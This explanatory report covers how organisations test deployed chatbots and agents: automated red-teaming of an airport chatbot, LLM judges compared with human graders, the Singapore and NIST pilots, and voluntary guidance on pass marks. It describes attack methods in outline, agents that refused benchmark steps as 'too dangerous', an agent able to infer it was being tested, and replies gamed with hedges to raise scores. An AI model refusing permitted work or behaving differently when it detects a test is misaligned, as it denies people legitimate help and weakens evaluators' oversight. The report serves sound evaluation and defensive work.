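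Automated attacks are also cheap to rerun. Any change to the model, the instructions or the document search may bring back an old fault, and the agency can't hire a team of testers for every update. Software can resend all the inputs that worked before and start looking for new ones overnight. The results will vary somewhat because both the target and the attacker model produce different text on each run. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend running the attacks several times instead of relying on a single success rate.

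Repeated tests can also support a limited comparison between versions of a model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare versions of GPT-4.1 that had received different training. Each version went through the same 1,500 audits, with 100 seeds for each of 15 kinds of failure. The researchers compared the scores seed by seed, which cancels out differences in how hard the seeds are. But scores within one kind of failure tended to move together, so the audits weren't independent. After allowing for this, the researchers dropped any claim that their training method was better than leaving the data alone.

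A benefits agency could use the same design to check whether an update had made its chatbot worse, using the same seeds, attacker model, judge and number of attempts before and after the update. It would also need some new seeds each time, because a contractor who fixes every fault that the same seeds reveal will eventually get a perfect score on them while other faults remain.

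## Tests of deployed systems

A working application combines a language model with document search, filters and a user interface, and any of these can cause a failure that a test of the model alone would miss. In February 2025, Singapore's regulator IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how outside firms test such applications in practice. They matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI, or were about to, with 16 specialist testing firms.

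### How the Singapore pilot worked

To qualify, an application had to use at least one language or multimodal model and be live or intended to go live. The tester had to be independent of both builder and deployer and run technical tests on the whole application. Some deployers and testers found each other, and the Foundation introduced the rest. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them only in beta or with selected users. Twelve served staff and five served the public. The applications aren't a random sample, so the pilot's counts can't be generalized to the industry.

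Each deployer chose which risks to test. Inaccurate or incomplete output was the most common choice, followed by breaches of sector rules and unsafe content. Ten cases used simulated conversations or edge cases, nine used test sets written for the application, seven used red-teaming and five used standard benchmarks. Most tests had a few hundred inputs, but two had tens or hundreds of thousands.

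The text of the Foundation's report lists 14 cases with LLM judges and 13 with human review, but its table reverses the figures. Either way, at least ten of the 17 cases used both. The Foundation concluded that judges are often necessary because human grading doesn't scale, but that they need careful prompts and extensive human checking.

That conclusion is practitioners' advice, not a measured result. IMDA and the Foundation didn't ask to see the test results, and the case reports mostly describe methods. The reports show that outside testing of a live application is feasible, often with 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and they record problems nobody had planned for. They can't show how often the applications failed, how often the judges were wrong, or whether testing reduced later harm. Measuring the effect on later harm would require following tested and untested applications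 after launch.

Finding suitable test data was the most common problem, reported in 13 cases. Five cases involved problems with the speed or availability of the application programming interface (API), and five involved problems with confidentiality. In four, testers couldn't see the steps inside the application, and in three, the same input produced different results on different runs. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), on a health chatbot, reports that fixed test sets were inadequate for an application whose content and context keep changing.

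Human experts helped to choose the risks, define the measures, label data, check the judges and interpret the results. Their role in defining measures is easy to underestimate because a term such as "faithfulness" can mean that the source documents support a reply or only that they don't contradict it. If an airport chatbot invents a shower in a lounge and the documents don't mention showers, the reply passes only under the second definition. A standard score for summaries may also weight every fact equally, although a wrong number of polyps can make a colonoscopy summary useless.

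At Changi General Hospital, the application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient. The testing firm Softserve first compared the final output with an expert's version. It then added two checks inside the application. One compared the facts the model had extracted with the expert's list, and the other ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline. Ordinary scripts made both comparisons, which reduced reliance on an LLM judge and helped locate errors.

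Other testers used experts more narrowly. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes a test of a Malaysian customer-service chatbot. The firm AIDX applied ten attack methods to prompts about culture, race, religion and general safety. Software scored the replies, and experts reviewed only the high-risk ones with low safety scores. This saves time and removes false alarms, but experts will not see a subtle religious insult that the software scores as safe.

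The pilot's report also contains testers' claims that need separate checking. Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, wrote that it takes about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. But 10,000 independent prompts have only a 63% chance of triggering such a failure, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. Leigh Bates, a partner at PwC, acknowledged that a judge might favour a target built on the same model family but said that PwC hadn't observed this in its assessments. The article gives no data, and the experiments on family preference showed that detecting this bias requires human labels and several models.

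IMDA later drew on the pilot for its Starter Kit, and the Foundation has continued the work in a Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

### Changi Airport's chatbot

Changi Airport Group's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. It filters each question, searches a store of airport information, generates a reply and checks the reply before sending it. Two firms tested it, one with attacks and one with simulated conversations. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes both tests but gives no failure rates.

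PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, attacked a copy of the chatbot with its Behaviour Elicitation Tool, which writes adversarial prompts and refines them based on the chatbot's replies. The airport selected six of the tool's 17 categories: false information, manipulation, hatred, crime, exploitation and violence.

The tool sent about 27,000 prompts. PRISM Eval's own LLM judge scored each reply from −2 for complete refusal to +4 for complete compliance with detailed harmful information. A score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. The case study defines only the ends of this scale, so it's unclear how much harmful content a reply could contain and still pass with a score of 2. The case study also reports no comparison between this judge and human graders.

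The tool's main result is the average number of steps needed to obtain an unwanted reply. This is more informative than a success rate because it shows roughly how much effort an attacker would need. But the average depends on how the tool counts attacks that never succeed. Suppose nine attacks are stopped after 100 unsuccessful steps and a tenth succeeds after five. The average is 5 if it covers only the successful attack and 90.5 if it covers all ten. The case study gives neither the average for AskMax nor the rule for calculating it.

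Even with the figure, the airport would have had no accepted pass mark. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with the bare models on its leaderboard, but acknowledged that the comparison was limited because AskMax has filters and document search. The airport therefore judged the results against its own expectations.

PRISM Eval upgraded its platform partway through the exercise. This broke the test scripts, and the team had to rewrite them to finish the remaining categories. The tool had been designed mainly for bare models, and the testers concluded that it needed more attack techniques suited to complete applications. The chatbot's developer spent about a week connecting it to the tool, and the airport and PRISM Eval each spent about 50 hours on the project.

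Guardrails AI, based in San Francisco, looked for ordinary failures instead. Its software simulated about 100 conversations on each topic in the airport's information store, and three automated graders checked the replies for invented facts, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. The first grader split each reply into claims and checked them against the store. The toxicity grader was a public detection model and the refusal grader was a classifier, so "LLM judge" describes the three graders only loosely.

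Guardrails AI tuned the graders over three or four rounds until their decisions matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport. Its reviewers also checked a sample of replies balanced across topics, which can reveal failures the graders missed. The case study reports no agreement rate.

The firm describes 100 conversations per topic as statistically robust. That is enough to find common faults, but a fault that affects 1% of conversations on a topic has a 37% chance of being missed. The software also used the same information store to generate the conversations and to check the replies, so if the store lists the wrong terminal for an airline, AskMax can repeat the error and still pass.

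Recurring patterns in the first results from the simulated conversations led the team to change its priorities halfway through the test. That is a good reason to run such a test early, though the case study doesn't identify the patterns or report whether AskMax improved afterwards.

### Singapore Airlines' search assistant

In a separate exercise with IMDA, the testing firm Resaro examined an assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website that answers travel questions from the airline's own documents. The airline had already tested it internally, and both organisations considered wrong or incomplete answers the main remaining risk. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the method in enough detail for others to follow.

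The test set had 2,800 questions. A language model generated about two-thirds of them from scratch. The rest came from the airline's internal tests and were altered in ways such as adding misspellings or substituting synonyms. Resaro left out deliberate attacks because it considered the application's existing safeguards sufficient.

Grading worked claim by claim. A model split the assistant's reply and the reference answer into separate statements. "Travellers require a visa and a passport valid for six months", for instance, contains two claims. A judge model then made two checks, which produced three scores:

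- Precision is the share of the reply's claims that the reference answer supports.
- Recall is the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the reply.
- F1 combines the two in a single figure.

If the reference answer has four claims and the reply includes three of them plus a false one, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. The scores would be the same whether the missing claim was the visa requirement or the airline's advice to arrive early. Resaro acknowledges this weakness and suggests weighting claims by importance in future tests.

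When the overall score was low, Resaro could use further measures to locate the fault. It checked whether the search had found all the necessary documents, whether it had returned irrelevant ones, and whether the documents supported each claim in the reply. These checks distinguish search failures from claims the language model made up, which need different fixes. Either could cause the benefits chatbot to give last year's payment rate.

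Resaro publishes none of the scores. The recall of 0.95 in its article is only an example of how to read the measure. The article also gives no error rate for the judge or for the model that split answers into claims. A model also wrote many of the reference answers, and an error in one could make a correct reply look wrong. Resaro proposes running each question several times in future, because the assistant's answer may vary between runs.

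### What automated scoring missed in a housing test

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil-rights organisation, tested whether several language models steered homebuyers towards different homes because of the buyers' race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which also argues for civil-rights requirements in AI testing, describes two weaknesses in the test's automated scoring.

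Staff who read the raw data found hallucinations and prompt-template failures that the scoring had missed. A prompt template is fixed text into which software inserts details such as the buyer's city and budget. If the software leaves out the budget, the model answers a different question from the one the tester intended, but its reply may still look normal to a judge. The letter doesn't give the number of errors staff found, so it shows that manual audits can catch them but not how often they occur.

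The other weakness was that the judge model's provider might withdraw it and break the test pipeline. A replacement judge would get the pipeline running again, but if the benefits agency tested its chatbot with one judge in spring and another in autumn, it couldn't tell whether a change in the score came from the chatbot or the judge. Grading some of the spring replies with both judges would help, but only if the agency did so before the first judge was withdrawn.

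In June 2026, the Alliance's research lab published *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, an audit of racial steering that may be the evaluation in the letter. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to recommend five zip codes to buyers described as Black, Hispanic or White, or with no race stated. They collected 20,160 data points across four cities. They used the correlation between a zip code's racial makeup and how often the model recommended it, rather than an LLM judge.

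Steering varied by city and by the buyer's stated preferences. For Black buyers in Chicago who described a family home, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended majority-Black areas on the South Side, often with fewer opportunities. The models mostly recommended North Side areas to other buyers with the same preferences. In Houston, stating preferences reversed the models' tendency to recommend majority-Black areas to Black buyers. An assessor who tested a housing chatbot only in Houston could therefore miss the steering found in Chicago.

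Even this simple scoring needed someone to look at the data. In some cities, Gemini 2.0 Flash's recommendations to White buyers varied so little that the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation, but a missing value doesn't mean that steering is absent. The study tested older models without internet access, so its rates don't apply to current housing applications.

### Human graders and testers in the ARIA pilot

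The US standards agency NIST relied much more on people in its pilot for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning meals and planning travel. The tasks stood in for more serious risks. Plot spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

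NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing. Model testing used fixed prompts to confirm that an application did what its developer claimed. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, and in field testing, people used it as they might in ordinary life. An application could break a rule by withholding permitted information as well as by releasing prohibited information, so it couldn't get a perfect result by refusing everything.

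Seven human annotators assessed 508 conversations, and red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10 (highest risk). The table shows its three published examples. The rows cover different applications and tasks, so scores should only be compared within a row.

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Human red-teaming | Field testing |
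|---|---|---|---|
| Application A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Application B, television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Application C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel and television applications looked safer with the fixed prompts than in the human tests. The meal-planning application looked riskier with the fixed prompts, perhaps because most of the eight prompts added a restriction or an awkward request, such as burgers for someone with coeliac disease. One level of testing therefore can't be assumed to substitute for another, although three examples are too few to establish which level usually makes applications look riskier.

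Users and annotators also judged the field tests differently. The meal planner scored 2.03 from users and 3.56 from annotators, while the television application scored 5.00 from users and 3.58 from annotators. Users may not know that a recipe contains an allergen, but they can easily tell when a reply has spoiled a story.

Human grading left many cases unresolved. Before calibration, NIST (2025) recorded 185 annotations that a rule had been broken, 445 that it hadn't and 111 in which the annotator couldn't tell. Another 223 had no determination because of the answer to an earlier question. These figures count annotations, not conversations, so they don't give a failure rate. They do show that people who replace an LLM judge still need clear rules and a way to settle disputes.

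### Judges and people across languages

Government institutes have compared LLM judges with human graders more directly, but they tested bare models and simulated agents, not deployed applications. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began with a proof of concept led by the US, UK and Singapore in November 2024. Its next two exercises covered chat replies and then AI agents, and both measured how often the LLM judge's pass/fail verdict differed from a person's.

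*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested chat replies from Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with up to 699 prompts per language. The judge was a third model, chosen from outside both families. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or the leakage of sensitive information, and two judges graded the complete record of each agent's actions.

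| Test and judge | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Chat replies, one judge | 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean; 5% or less in the other four |
| Agents, larger closed judge | 15–36%, depending on the language |
| Agents, smaller open judge | 23–41%, depending on the language |

In the agent test, the average disagreement was about 23% for the larger judge and 28% for the smaller one, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The institute concluded that judges can't yet reliably replace people in assessing an agent's actions. The two exercises used different models, tasks and judges, so the higher figures for agents suggest, but don't prove, that agents are harder to grade.

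The chat figures are also less reassuring than they look. People rated about 79% of the chat replies acceptable, averaged over languages and models. A judge that accepted every reply would therefore have disagreed with them about 21% of the time, not much more often than the actual judge did in Japanese. The comparison is rough because acceptance rates varied by language.

The chat judge's most common mistake was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The target explained the requirements for the sample and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and carried a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to enable the test.

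A judge could miss local context even when disagreement was low. In Cantonese, where disagreement was 5% or less, annotators found that the judge overlooked encouragement of harmful ideas unless the reply included detailed steps. It also failed to recognise that some apparently private information was deliberately public. The Cantonese test covered only privacy and intellectual property, and left out the jailbreak prompts that caused the most disagreement in other non-English languages.

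LLM judges often treated an agent's partial compliance as safe. When an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification, people failed it for starting, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. Judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so a single correction for leniency wouldn't work in every language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

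Some of the disagreement may have come from the human annotators. Most languages in the chat test had few annotators and little cross-checking, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. They were also checking the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own and lowered the measured disagreement. After feedback on this point, the agent test kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, though annotators could still consult them.

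The judge prompt caused avoidable errors too. Each judge had to decide whether the user's request was malicious before grading the agent, although the testers already knew the answer. The judges classified one request, to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, as benign. France's team wrote a prompt that removed this step and asked only what the agent had done. As a proof of concept, they ran it on the full set of tasks with another model.

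South Korea's team compared larger and smaller versions of several models. The larger versions usually passed more tasks, but one passed fewer fraud tasks than its smaller counterpart. The team couldn't determine whether the larger model had behaved worse or the judges had mislabelled some results.

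## Official guidance on automated grading and red-teaming

Governments and industry bodies have started to publish guidance on LLM judges and automated red-teaming, all of it voluntary. IMDA released version 1.0 of its Starter Kit in January 2026, with feedback from more than 60 companies. It covers five risks in complete applications: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its best-practice guide for third-party assessors who run existing automated tests on AI models.

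Two US documents are drafts. The first, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks. NIST's AI evaluation centre, then called CAISI and by October CAISSI, released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network still cited the draft in July, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version since. The second, NIST AI 200-2, is a wider framework for testing AI systems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced it in August, with comments due by 6 October.

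Industry has added its own advice. FINOS, an open-source foundation for financial services, includes a control on LLM judges in its AI governance framework, and Google published a method for auditing judges in October 2026.

### Deciding whether to automate

The International Network asks assessors to make automation a deliberate choice. It also suggests using automated tests as a baseline or a screening tool, with periodic human review.

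Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST's draft on benchmarks describes automated benchmarks as most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective, keep changing or involve people along the way. For the benefits chatbot, automated benchmarks would therefore suit questions about current payment rates, at least until the rates change, but would be less suitable for assessing whether a reply would mislead an anxious claimant. Testers use LLM judges mainly for assessments like the latter, so human checking matters most where a judge would save the most work.

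NIST AI 200-2 starts with what the organisation needs to know. Its four stages are to articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. It has no standard list of tests. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, sees this as a strength and suggests that anyone who relies on the results ask what the testers were trying to learn, why they chose these measures, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they didn't test. A benefits agency could ask the same questions of a contractor who submits a test report.

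The choice of what to measure can also hide discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations told NIST that the highest-stakes decisions in its housing evaluation were about what to measure. They asked for explicit tests of unequal treatment and unequal outcomes in high-stakes areas, and for legal and compliance staff to help design them. In the benefits case, a tester could send the same question under names that suggest different ethnic origins and compare the advice. A judge that grades one reply at a time would miss the difference if each reply looked acceptable on its own.

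### Checking the judge against people

IMDA says LLM judges should supplement expert judgement, not replace it. For red-teaming, it also encourages people to review a sample of the judge's labels, since judges may not be good enough on subjective topics where even people disagree.

Moonshot, the testing toolkit from IMDA's AI Verify Foundation, uses the classifier Llama Guard 2 to grade replies to the AILuminate safety benchmark. The developers chose Llama Guard 2 because it missed fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives. That is a sensible criterion for a safety test, but a grader that misses few unacceptable replies may also wrongly flag more acceptable ones, so testers need to measure both kinds of error.

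The International Network is more specific about validation, asking assessors to compare the judge with human judgements on a representative sample and check it for bias and calibration. It also suggests prediction-powered inference and asks for the same rubric and grader for every model in a comparison. Using one judge doesn't guarantee equal treatment, as Fiedler's comparison of two small models showed, so the validation sample needs replies from each model.

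When failures are rare, a representative sample contains too few of them to measure a judge's sensitivity. If 4% of replies are bad, a random 100 will include only about four bad ones. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) instead recommends having people check equal numbers from each class of verdict, using records that were not used to write the rubric. For live systems, FINOS similarly recommends that people review the outputs the judge flags, those it judges with low confidence and a random sample of those it passes.

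Testers have to scale up the counts from such a sample before they can use them. In the benefits example, the judge flagged 160 of 2,000 replies and passed 1,840. Suppose caseworkers check 100 from each group and find 40 bad replies among the flags and one among the passes. Each flagged reply in the sample stands for 1.6 replies, and each passed one stands for 18.4. The judge therefore caught about 64 bad replies and missed about 18, which gives a sensitivity of 78%. The unscaled counts, 40 of 41, would put it at 98%. Checking only a few passes gives a very unreliable estimate of what the judge misses, since one more bad reply among the 100 passes would have lowered the sensitivity estimate to 63%.

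For judges that return scores, FINOS suggests measuring the correlation with experts' scores. A high correlation can hide a consistent error. A judge that always scores two levels above the experts correlates perfectly with them, yet it may pass replies that they would fail. The tester should also report the average difference between the judge's scores and the experts'.

FINOS also advises testers to revise the judge's prompt after comparing its grades with people's, so they then need fresh labels. Overfitting is a practical risk, since RAND's study of autograders found that automatic prompt optimisation often overfitted to synthetic validation data. Testers would prevent this by following the International Network's general rule, which is to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another.

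Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google recommends comparing LLM judges with experts using a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa, rather than raw agreement.

### Using more than one judge

Google also recommends giving each judge a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, to avoid a halo effect, in which polished writing raises the score for accuracy. In RAND's study, however, splitting the criteria consistently did worse than using a single rubric, which cut grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points.

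Google wants to keep one quality from influencing the score for another, while RAND measured how far the final scores were from the correct ones. Splitting may still help when polish is a known problem, as it could be with a benefits chatbot that gives wrong advice in a confident tone. A tester with a labelled sample can try both designs and keep the one that makes fewer of the errors that matter.

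Both Google and the International Network suggest running several judges on the same output. Lagonsin reports Google's view that comparing at least two models can reveal a decline in grading quality without immediate human review. A sudden rise in disagreement is a useful warning because it shows that something has changed. Agreement is weaker evidence that the grading is still sound, because the judges may miss the same errors.

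### How many prompts, and how many runs

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases when the risk is higher. The table shows which failure rates a test of each size can rule out if it finds no failures, using the exact calculation behind the rule of three. The calculation assumes random, independent prompts and a grader that makes no mistakes.

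| Prompts, with no failures found | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 13% |

These sizes are large enough to reveal a common fault, such as a chatbot that misreads one housing question in five, but not to show that serious errors are rare. IMDA acknowledges that detecting rare failures requires far larger tests, but it repeats the 10,000-prompt error from the Singapore pilot. It also suggests generating extra prompts from a small seed set when data is scarce. Those prompts resemble one another, so the test is weaker than its size implies.

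As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20% to 30% for the reported result. With IMDA's 200 prompts, that would leave 40 to 60 for the final test, and a test with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 5% to 7%. The Network notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages, so a tester with a small set should write more items before dividing it.

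A single run of each prompt can also mislead, because the chatbot may answer differently next time. IMDA recommends repeating the whole test or, if money is short, a subset such as the prompts that produced borderline replies. Repeating only those prompts shows whether the borderline replies are stable, but it misses any prompt that got a good answer the first time and would get a dangerous one the next. IMDA also suggests reporting the best and worst scores across runs. These scores depend on the number of runs, since more runs give more chances for a bad one.

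Repeat runs were the main subject of Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and the Princeton researchers want it to be a basic requirement. They tested 14 leading models as agents, with five runs per task and more than 500 benchmark runs in all. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Their reliability measures cover four qualities:

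- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it copes with rewording, changed data formats and technical faults.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks set limits and how much harm results.

The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. Five runs are also too few to reliably catch occasional errors. A task that fails one time in ten will succeed in all five runs 59% of the time.

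They also found that grading errors can distort some measures more than others. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, some of the reference results were wrong. An agent that solved one of these tasks and was confident in its work looked overconfident, because the benchmark marked the work as a failure. When the researchers used only tasks with verified grading, predictability scores rose for nearly every agent. An LLM judge could cause the same distortion by marking correct work as wrong.

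Google's method tests a judge's consistency by having it grade the same saved output several times. Repeating the whole test wouldn't isolate the judge, because the target's output may also vary. Large swings in the grades suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. Consistent grades can still be wrong, so the check is more useful for ruling out a judge than for confirming that it is accurate.

### Records that let other people check the result

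The International Network asks assessors to keep two sets of logs, one for the work of the system being tested and one for the judge's grading. It also asks them to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates and the scoring settings. Another assessor can then use these records to find out whether a low score came from the system being tested, a change in the judge or a fault in the software.

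People still have to read some of the logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which models had scored unexpectedly low. Reading a few transcripts showed that the agent had sometimes refused key steps as "too dangerous". A keyword search found some refusals but missed others, because models refused in many different ways. The team, which includes staff from the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, advises testers to read transcripts that barely passed or failed, runs that succeeded suspiciously fast, and extra examples of rare but important cases.

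Logs can also expose faults in the test itself that an average score would not reveal. In AgentHarm, researchers discovered only later that error messages showed the agent a file path containing the word "benchmark", from which it could infer that it was being tested.

The Princeton researchers say NIST's draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and they want NIST to make it a prerequisite for judging the safety of agents. They used an LLM judge to check complete transcripts against rules on, for example, identity checks and correct payments. For each violation, the judge had to quote the evidence and rate the severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, which final accuracy scores alone would not have shown. The comment gives no error rate for the judge, but readers can use the quoted evidence to check each reported violation.

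Publishing real transcripts would be harder for a benefits agency because claimants' messages contain private information. The agency could publish results from invented cases and let an assessor read the real transcripts under a confidentiality agreement.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's letter recommends that testers document in advance a procedure for replacing the judge model if its provider withdraws it. The letter also calls for guidance on what to do when a test finds harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose.

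### What the guidance says about attacks

Among these documents, IMDA's guidance covers red-teaming most fully. IMDA includes harmless probing as well as deliberate attacks, and suggests three measures: the share of acceptable replies, the share of refusals, and the number of turns before an unsafe reply. It prefers simple scoring, such as harmful or not harmful, because people find detailed scales hard to apply consistently.

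The case for harmless probing comes partly from an exercise that IMDA ran in late 2024 with partners in nine Asian countries. Experts in each country listed local stereotypes and then tested models in their own languages. They found that cultural bias was fairly common in everyday use, without any attack. Gender bias was the most frequent kind, especially in caregiving situations. An attacker model instructed only to break the safeguards might never generate the ordinary questions that reveal this bias.

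IMDA is more tentative about automated red-teaming, which it calls a developing field and illustrates with the Changi Airport test. It says that an organisation without the resources to build a benchmark can use red-teaming instead. Red-teaming works for finding faults, but not for estimating how often ordinary claimants get bad advice.

The International Network's guide excludes red-teaming, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. An assessor can therefore follow the whole guide without attacking the system. The guide contains no advice on how many attack attempts to allow, when to stop or what access to give the attacker model. Its advice on validating judges also needs adapting for red-teaming, because the validation sample should include replies that an adaptive search has selected.

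The guide focuses on capability tests, which measure how well a model performs a task. It also excludes tests of how models are inclined to behave, leaves most problems specific to agents to other documents and does not cover how to interpret results. If a contractor tells the benefits agency that its test followed the Network's best practice, the agency should ask separately about attacks, and about the document search and filters around the model. The Network suggests combining automated tests with other methods. NIST's benchmark draft is similarly narrow, though CAISI said it expected to publish guidelines on other kinds of evaluation.

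### Setting a pass mark

IMDA lets organisations change the pass mark they set before testing if they can justify the change, for example tightening it when the harms turn out to be worse than expected. IMDA allows no failures on the benchmark for illegal content, such as terrorist material, or for high-stakes topics, such as self-harm. It acknowledges that an application that passes may still fail in unusual cases.

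Where no absolute limit exists, IMDA suggests comparing the application with human performance, similar applications, the underlying model or an earlier version. Small tests make such comparisons unreliable. If an old chatbot gives bad advice 4% of the time and a new one 8%, a test with 200 separate prompts for each has a margin of error of about ±4.6 percentage points on the difference, so it might not distinguish the doubled failure rate from chance.

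Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe replies, which agencies can adjust. The pass mark allows some failures on the grounds that most users are harmless and no application can resist every clever attack. However, even one case of the most serious failures, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation.

A judge's errors can decide whether an application passes. If a judge with a specificity of 0.95 graded all 1,600 prompts, a flawless chatbot would score 95% on average and fall below the pass mark nearly half the time. If the limit were zero failures, it would almost never pass. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 would have a one in five chance of missing a single dangerous reply. People therefore need to confirm the failures a judge flags before an agency applies a zero-failure limit, and to check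 the replies it passes for failures it missed.

Passing thresholds also encourage developers to optimize for the test. Marks notes that NIST AI 200-2 discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. A contractor who learns that the judge rewards caution could add "please check with a caseworker" to every reply, raising the score without correcting any advice. The draft recommends combining several methods, including tests in real conditions, as NIST did in its ARIA pilot.

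### From guidance to technical standards

Formal standards are moving more slowly. NIST has tried to speed them up with "zero drafts", which are proposals that it writes and revises after collecting comments, then submits to a standards body. It took comments on an outline for an AI testing standard until 12 September 2025 and planned to send the text to the AI committee of ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations. NIST expects its zero drafts to change during formal standardisation, so testers can't yet treat the outline as a settled requirement.

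IMDA and FINOS connect their advice to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. FINOS also links LLM judges to its controls on testing and on monitoring systems in use. These links help a bank fit a judge into its existing procedures, but following good procedures is not evidence that the judge's verdicts are correct.

An ISO/IEC vocabulary that the Princeton researchers cite defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. By this definition, a judge that makes the same mistake on every run is unreliable, even though it is consistent.

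### The guidance side by side

The table brings together the main advice from IMDA, the International Network, FINOS and Google.

| Subject | What they ask for | What the tester still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Human validation | IMDA: experts check a sample of verdicts. International Network: compare with people on a representative sample. FINOS: compare with experts, then review flags and some passes. Google: measure agreement beyond chance. | How many labels to collect and how accurate the judge must be |
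| Judge disclosure | International Network: record the judge's prompts and settings. FINOS: ideally, have the judge explain its verdicts. | What to show buyers, regulators and the public |
| Logs | International Network: keep the judge's logs as well as the target's. | Who may read them |
| Repeat runs | IMDA: repeat all or part of the test. International Network: run each question several times. Google: regrade the same output. | How many runs are enough |
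| Red-teaming | IMDA: use people, software or both, and review some of the judge's labels. International Network: out of scope. | The attacker's budget, its access and when to stop |
| Pass thresholds | IMDA: set them before testing, with zero failures for the gravest content. | The level for everything else |

All four recommend that people check the judge, but none sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity in its advice on judges. A single minimum would be hard to choose because a judge that is adequate when failures are common can be poor when they are rare. Without a minimum, however, a tester could follow all this advice while using a judge that misses four in ten bad replies, as long as they had measured that rate.

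## What laws require, and whether automated tests can satisfy them

Most of the main AI laws in the European Union and the United States require a company to test, document its tests or publish information about them, and they let the company choose the grader. None of the main laws bans testers from using an LLM judge or accepts its verdict as sufficient proof of compliance. What an automated result can prove therefore depends on general terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", which regulators and courts have hardly begun to apply to automated grading.

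### The EU's testing duty for the most powerful models

The EU AI Act places special testing duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which broadly means models at least as capable as the most advanced ones on the market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A contractor who builds a benefits chatbot on top of such a model wouldn't have these duties.

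Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires developers to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*).

Automated red-teaming suits the adversarial part well because the goal is to find risks. The developer then has to act on them, so a record of successful attacks with no fixes would meet only part of the duty.

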